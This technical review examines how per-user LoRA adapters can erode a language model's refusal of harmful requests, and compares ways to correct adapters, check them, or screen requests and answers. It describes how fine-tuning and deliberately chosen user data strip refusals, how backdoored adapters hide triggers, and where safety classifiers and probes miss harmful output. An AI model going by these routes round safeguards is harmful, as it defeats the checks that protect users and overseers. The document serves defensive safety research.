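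Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the horror-film murderer, refused 23.5 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent. The Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9 percent and the Queen Catherine version 94 percent. The judge, GPT-4o, checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. A menacing speech with no useful content could therefore count as a failure to refuse, and the villain versions probably produced more of these speeches.

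These figures appear to come from full fine-tuning, so they may overstate the effect of an adapter. Zhao, Hu and colleagues also trained rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices, the same ones OPPU changes. With a training method designed to preserve safety, the adapters reduced safety by only about 1 percent. Full fine-tuning with the same method lowered the Llama model's average refusal rate from 95 to 87 percent. This suggests that adapters reduce safety less with this kind of data, but it doesn't show how safe an adapter is without the protective method.

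A character's data resemble a user's in that both consist of ordinary requests and replies in one person's voice. Someone who writes aggressively or likes dark fiction would plausibly end up with a less cautious adapter than someone who writes polite business emails, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained a separate reward model for each user. Reward models score answers instead of writing them, so they don't refuse requests, and the study is only indirectly relevant to the removal of safety behavior. Scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent when the models learned the preferences of simulated users. The scores stayed about the same when the models learned from the study's only real people, five annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The annotators mostly agreed with each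 other, so there was little to personalize.

Other studies personalize the model through the prompt rather than the weights. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that giving a model memories of its user raised harmful compliance by 15.8 to 243.7 percent relative to the same model without them. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), telling the model about the user's mental health condition usually made it slightly more likely to refuse, including on harmless tasks. With a jailbreak added, the same disclosure raised Gemini 3 Pro's harm score from 22.8 to about 28 percent. Personal information can evidently shift refusal in either direction without any training.

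The claim that personal adapters would weaken refusal is therefore an inference from experiments on general fine-tuning, which use similar models, similar adapters and harmless data. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports the same loss of safety with two variants of LoRA. The inference is fairly strong for adapters trained on general conversation and weak for adapters that only learn someone's taste in movies. A user's past conversations might also include the assistant's own refusals, which the standard instruction sets mostly lack, and training on them could help preserve refusal.

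### Why an average over users can mislead

Even if personal adapters are safe on average, some could still be unsafe. In Cao and colleagues' runs, changing only the random seed made a large difference, and in 4 of their 40 combinations of model and data set, refusal counted as weakened with some seeds but not with others. Personal adapters would vary with both the seed and the user's data.

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 adapters and finds that they comply with 5 percent of harmful requests on average. Every adapter might be close to 5 percent, or 950 might comply with 2 percent and the other 50 with 62 percent. In the second case, a service with a million users would have 50,000 whose model complies with most harmful requests.

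Rarer failures are hard to find by sampling. If one adapter in 1,000 has lost its refusals, about 1,000 of a million users have such an adapter, yet a random sample of 1,000 adapters has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Some users might also cause the failure on purpose, since they supply the training data. An adapter that passed a test last month may also fail it now if the service has since retrained it on newer conversations.

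## Three ways to keep refusal when every user has an adapter

A provider with a million adapters has roughly three options. It can correct each adapter to reduce its damage to refusal, check each one before using it, or arrange the service so that refusal doesn't depend on the adapted weights.

### Correcting the adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a correction that several later ones build on. It starts from the change that post-training made to each weight matrix:

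V = W_aligned − W_base

The method compares the adapter's update BA with its projection onto the directions that V writes to. If the cosine between the two is below a cutoff, the method replaces the update with the projection. Suppose V writes only to the first two of three output entries, and an update writes (1, 1, 6). Its projection is (1, 1, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.23, so with a cutoff of 0.35 the method would replace the update. The idea is that refusal weakens when fine-tuning moves a matrix in directions that alignment didn't use. The correction needs only the base and aligned weights, with no data or further training.

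Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, the same kind that OPPU gives each user. They used 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples as training data. The summary score in the table measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Version | Summary score | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 50.7% | 45.5% |
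| Llama 2 7B | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA | 49.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safe LoRA | 49.0% | 10.3% |

The correction changed about 11 percent of the adapted matrices in Llama 2 and 35 percent in Llama 3. For a Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca's general instructions, which contain nothing harmful, it lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 86.7 to 6.7 percent. Both compliance rates come from searching the model's responses for stock phrases.

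The projection is stranger than it looks. The standard formula is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and if V is square and has full rank, this equals the identity matrix, which changes nothing. (The formula did restore safety in one test, so either V lacked full rank or rounding errors distorted the result.) By default, Hsu and colleagues use a faster substitute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. C isn't a projection. It multiplies an update's component along each of V's output directions by the square of the matching singular value, divided by ‖V‖. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so if V has 4,096 rows and a norm of 4, the average factor is about 0.001. Unless V is enormous, the formula shrinks most of an update almost to nothing, and correcting a matrix is close to deleting its part of the adapter.

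One of their results looks just like deletion. They trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, then corrected every matrix. Harmful compliance fell from 95.8 percent to 3.0 percent, the original model's rate, and the model scored 6.34 on a conversation test, compared with 6.31 for the original.

In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measure how far each layer's update lies from its projection and delete the ten furthest updates from the adapter. In Llama 2 7B trained on summaries mixed with harmful examples, this cut harmful compliance from 25.3 to 6.9 percent, slightly better than the 8.6 percent they measured for Safe LoRA. In Gemma 7B it cut compliance from 70.5 to 25.6 percent, still far above the original 9.3. Summary scores barely fell in either model. Their distance measure shifts and rescales Euclidean distance by the same amounts for every layer, so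 it ranks the layers just as Euclidean distance would. Large updates tend to lie far from their projections simply because they are large, so the method may mostly be removing the largest updates.

*SaLoRA* acts during training instead. Its developers ran the model on about 300 harmful requests with refusals and found the 32 directions along which each matrix's outputs were largest. A fixed matrix then removes whatever the adapter would write along them:

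correction = (I − UUᵀ)BA

Here I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the 32 directions. The provider can multiply the fixed matrix into B after training, so the fixed matrix takes no extra space. The adapter file still doubles in size, because with SaLoRA it also stores the adapter's starting values.

After a Llama 3.1 8B model was trained on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama Guard classified 2.9 percent of its answers as harmful with SaLoRA, 8.5 percent with Safe LoRA and 11.7 percent with ordinary LoRA. For a Mistral 7B model, the figures were 31.7, 63.0 and 82.5 percent, compared with 47.8 percent before training. The requests used to build SaLoRA's safety matrix and those used to test it both came from AdvBench, so the results may overstate how well SaLoRA works.

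The utility test used different training data and only Llama 2 7B. Average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 62.9 percent with SaLoRA and 59.2 percent with LoRA. That advantage depends on specially chosen starting values for the adapter. With ordinary starting values, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA, so blocking the 32 directions does hinder learning. Blocking them also doesn't keep the model's activations along those directions fixed, because changes in earlier layers still alter the inputs to the frozen weights.

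### The same correction can succeed in one model and fail in another

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspicious parts of an update instead of removing them. They also start from V, but they find the main directions it reads from as well as those it writes to. This splits an update into four parts. One part both reads and writes along alignment directions, two do only one of these, and the last does neither. The method keeps the fully aligned part and multiplies each of the others by

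1 / (1 + E / (E_aligned + 0.05 × E_total))

where E is the part's squared norm. Suppose the squared norms are 2 for the aligned part, 1 for each mixed part and 6 for the rest. The mixed parts shrink to 71 percent of their size and the rest to 29 percent. No part can shrink below about 5 percent, however much it dominates the update.

They trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples, then compared several corrections. Utility in the table is how accurately the models follow detailed instructions.

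| Version | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful compliance | Llama 3.2 3B, utility | Gemma 3 4B, harmful compliance | Gemma 3 4B, utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

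Of the four corrections, only CSULoRA worked in both models. It kept about 60 percent of LoRA's utility gain in the Llama model and all of it in the Gemma model. The comparison somewhat favors CSULoRA, since the older methods ran with their default settings and might have done better after tuning. But CSULoRA has no cutoff to tune, which helps a provider that can't adjust settings for each user. The refusal counts come from a list of phrases that includes "it is illegal", so an answer that gives this warning and then helps would count as a refusal.

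Safe LoRA's results are the most worrying for a provider, because the same default settings kept the Gemma model nearly as safe as the original but did nothing for the Llama model.

### Do the corrections need a safety subspace?

Safe LoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA and CSULoRA all use V as a record of what safety training did. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found that V's main directions matter as much for ordinary learning as for safety, and concluded that filtering along them is unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of utility. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues accept that V may be only a rough proxy for the effect of safety training.

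The tables above nevertheless include large gains in safety with little loss in task performance. The subspace may have little to do with these gains. Harmful examples made up only 5 to 9 percent of the data in the mixed training runs, and a learned summary style may survive shrinking the update better than harmful compliance does. In that case, shrinking the adapter along random directions might work equally well. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of an update, harmfulness fell about as fast with random directions as with alignment directions. But they removed the part that Safe LoRA is designed to keep, so this isn't a direct test. Their results for keeping only that part varied from model to model, much as Safe LoRA's do.

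The case against distinct safety subspaces therefore casts more doubt on the explanation for these corrections than on their measured results. But without a reliable explanation, a provider can't predict which models or users a correction will fail for, so it has to test the corrected adapters. Retraining each adapter on a single refusal, as Zhang, He and colleagues did, doesn't assume that such subspaces exist, but it adds a training step for every user and requires the same testing.

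### Checking each adapter

The most direct check is to send each adapted model a few hundred harmful requests and judge the answers. With 300 requests per model and 128 tokens per answer, a million adapted models would generate about 38 billion tokens, and a judge would have to read 300 million answers. The provider would need to repeat this whenever it retrained the adapters.

Inspecting the weights takes far less compute because it doesn't require running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, again with rank 8 on the query and value matrices. Ten came from supervised training on good answers. Fourteen came from DPO, a common form of preference tuning, with the preferences reversed, so that eight learned to prefer the more harmful of two answers and six learned to prefer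 the less helpful one. Another ten came from writing a steering direction into the adapter's weights, and the last four came from a pilot study.

A simple classifier using features such as each update's size, stable rank and main directions perfectly distinguished adapters trained toward harm from those trained toward unhelpfulness, though the test set had only five adapters. The two groups differed only in their training data. When Paul trained a classifier on the DPO adapters and applied it to the steered ones, it failed, rating every steered adapter healthier than every DPO adapter. But the steered adapters produced only incoherent text, so working adapters made by another method might not be misclassified in the same way.

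The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across 24 adapters. The classifier could have produced this correlation just by detecting the training method, because all the healthy adapters in that group came from supervised training and all the others from DPO. Its scores were close to 0 for the healthy adapters and close to 1 for the rest, with little in between. The high-scoring group included adapters trained toward unhelpfulness, which complied with only 15.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy adapters and 26.6 percent for those trained toward harm.

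Among the adapters trained toward harm, the size of the update alone predicted compliance almost perfectly. That may not hold for personal adapters, where a large update could just reflect a user's long history. If a provider trains every adapter with the same code, the training method won't vary, but the provider would still have to spot lost refusals among adapters that differ only in their users' data. Paul's adapters were all deliberately trained to be good or bad. With less extreme data, Springer and colleagues' overlap score, which also requires the finished weight change, had no clear relationship to harmfulness in LoRA adapters.

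Checking the weights may work better for detecting deliberate tampering. A backdoored adapter produces harmful behavior only when the input contains a hidden trigger, so an ordinary refusal test would miss it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and clean adapters in three families of small models. The poisoned adapters' updates were more concentrated in a few directions. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a similar method for finding image-model adapters trained on child sexual abuse material without generating any images. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors an adapter while it is in use. It checks the few numbers that A produces, at about 5 percent of the places where the adapter acts, and rejects inputs that cause a sharp spike. Because it is built to catch triggers, it could miss a general loss of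 refusal.

A frozen probe measures something closer to refusal itself. The provider loads an adapter, runs each test request through the model once, and applies the probe just before the answer would begin. This requires no generated text and no judge. Cao and colleagues found that the probe ranks fine-tuned versions of one model fairly well by how much refusal they have lost.

The probe's score doesn't translate directly into a compliance rate. Versions of Qwen3 32B that had lost some refusal kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance with harmful requests had risen by at most 8 points. A provider would therefore have to calibrate the score on its own model by testing a sample of adapters in full.

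The results also depend on the choice of test requests. On XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe prompts, the median separation was 0.80 of its original value where refusal had weakened and 0.96 where it hadn't. The difference between the two cases was about three times as large on Cao and colleagues' main test set.

That main set had 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests, so checking each adapter takes 576 passes through the model. A user with 14 exchanges a day sends about 98 prompts a week. If the service retrained and checked adapters weekly, it would run nearly six times as many test prompts as real ones for that user. A smaller set would take less compute but give a noisier score.

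### Keeping refusal out of the adapter's reach

A provider can also use classifiers to screen requests before they reach the model, answers before they reach the user, or both. Because these classifiers are separate models, users' adapters can't weaken them, and the provider can test them once for everyone. A classifier with 1 billion parameters does about an eighth as much arithmetic per token as a chat model with 8 billion, and every user shares the same copy.

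Such classifiers also make mistakes. Paul compared the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard with GPT-4o. Llama Guard labelled 99.4 percent of the steered adapters' incoherent answers unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 harmful. That error would do little damage in a working service, because users lose nothing when a filter blocks gibberish. Missing harmful answers is more serious, and Llama Guard passed three from the adapter trained longest toward harm. In two of them, the model declined the explicit request and then offered help toward the same goal. An adapter that only partly weakens refusal might produce many answers like these.

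Probes on the chat model's own activations can screen requests with even less compute. Cao and colleagues tested two such probes on harmful requests from unfamiliar sources and on harmless requests written to look harmful. The table shows how many requests of each kind the probes flagged across the original aligned models.

| Where the probe reads | Unfamiliar harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful |
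| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the chat template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

At the original cutoffs, one probe misses between 49 and 73 percent of the harmful requests, and the other blocks many harmless ones. Earlier results showed that benign fine-tuning also weakens the template probe. The provider could avoid this by running the request through the shared model without the adapter, so the activations always come from the aligned model. This requires processing every prompt twice.

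The service could also have the unadapted model begin each answer. If that model starts to refuse, the service returns the refusal. Otherwise, the adapted model writes the whole answer. Since the first few words often determine whether a model refuses, this should preserve most of the unadapted model's refusals while adding only one more pass over the prompt and a few tokens. It would also preserve mistaken refusals. It wouldn't catch an adapter that gives harmful answers to harmless questions, as in emergent misalignment, so the service would still need to screen answers.

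Another way to protect refusal is to personalize without changing the weights. The service can put a user's preferences or past conversations in the prompt and leave the weights as the provider tested them. But the prompt can also weaken refusal, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found for memories about the user.

Prompts can also strengthen refusal, but only if the adapted model still follows them. *SaLoRA* tested Self-Reminder, a method that adds a safety reminder to the input. It cut the share of harmful answers from 23.7 to 11.7 percent for a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, but only from 82.5 to 79.6 percent for Mistral 7B.

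Shared modules, such as the common updates in Sui and colleagues' LINEUP, are a compromise between prompts and private adapters. Testing each shared update before release wouldn't be enough, because two updates that are harmless alone might weaken refusal together.

### Relaxing refusal on purpose

Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on who is asking. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask about a Nipah virus isolate, while the same question from a stranger could be a security risk. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) proposes that providers relax refusal one subject at a time for users whose credentials they have checked. The provider trains a small adapter for each subject and keeps it on its own servers. An authorized user can query the model with that adapter loaded but never receives the file.

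Each adapter moves activations away from refusal on its own subject and leaves them unchanged on everything else. The table shows refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B on expert-level questions in three hazardous subjects and on general harmful requests.

| Subject allowed | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
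| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

PALETTE removes most refusals on the permitted subject, but it also reduces refusals on other subjects. Permitting chemistry lowered the refusal rate on biology questions by about 18 percentage points, and permitting cybersecurity lowered the rate on general harmful requests by 14 points. An earlier method that steers activations while the model runs affected other subjects much more. With that method, permitting chemistry halved refusals on cybersecurity. PALETTE lowered average scores on general ability tests by about one point or less.

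Besides refusing less, the model gave useful answers. On permitted subjects, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 1–5 percent to 45–66 percent. On subjects that were still off limits, it answered an average of 7 percent correctly, compared with 41 percent for the steering method.

Providers can add adapters together to permit several subjects. When one model was allowed to produce both hate speech and disinformation, its refusal rate fell to 6.6 percent for hate speech and 12.2 percent for disinformation. The method can also make a model refuse more. One test profile describes a publisher for Arab readers who wants the model to avoid harmless topics such as pork and alcohol. The original Llama 2 7B handled 34.5 percent of the disallowed requests correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for the adapted model.

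For a service with personal adapters, the main attraction is that a user's permissions depend on a credential check rather than on how that user's data changed the weights. Each permission has a defined scope, and the provider can withdraw it by not loading the file. The weak point is the check, which Tan, Song and colleagues assume already works. Leakage also got worse when they left a closely related subject out of the examples the model should keep refusing, so a provider would need to cover neighboring subjects well. A permission adapter would also have to work alongside the user's personal adapter, which may already have shifted the activations the permission adapter was trained on.

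### Costs, premises and control of the weights

| | Cost | Premise in dispute | What the provider must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the adapter | A few matrix multiplications per adapter for Safe LoRA; extra preparation before training for SaLoRA | That alignment's weight changes, or a few output directions, mark out what refusal needs | The adapter and, for corrections based on V, the base and aligned weights |
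| Check the adapter | Almost nothing for weights; hundreds of model passes per version for a probe | That scores learned from known adapters hold for new ones | The adapter, from the check until it serves a request |
| Keep refusal outside | Nothing extra per adapter, but more work on every request | That a separate classifier or the unadapted model catches enough harm | The whole path from request to answer |

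Correction adds little work per user because the provider computes C once and reuses it for everyone. Hsu and colleagues computed it in under a hundredth of a second per layer. Checking an adapter takes the same amount of compute however often its user opens the service, so it best suits a small number of busy adapters. The compute needed for screening grows with use, so screening is the easiest of the three to run for a million mostly idle users.

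Screening also depends least on the disputed theories of refusal. An output classifier works the same way whether an adapter erased a direction, damaged particular weights or changed how answers begin. It still has to recognize harmful answers, and the errors found in Llama Guard show that a provider can't assume it will.

None of the three methods protects a model whose weights the user has downloaded, because that user can leave out the correction, skip the check or run the model without the classifiers. If a service keeps the model but lets users own their adapter files, as OPPU's developers wanted, it can record a fingerprint of each file it has corrected or checked and refuse to load any other version. It would have to correct or check the adapter again after every change.
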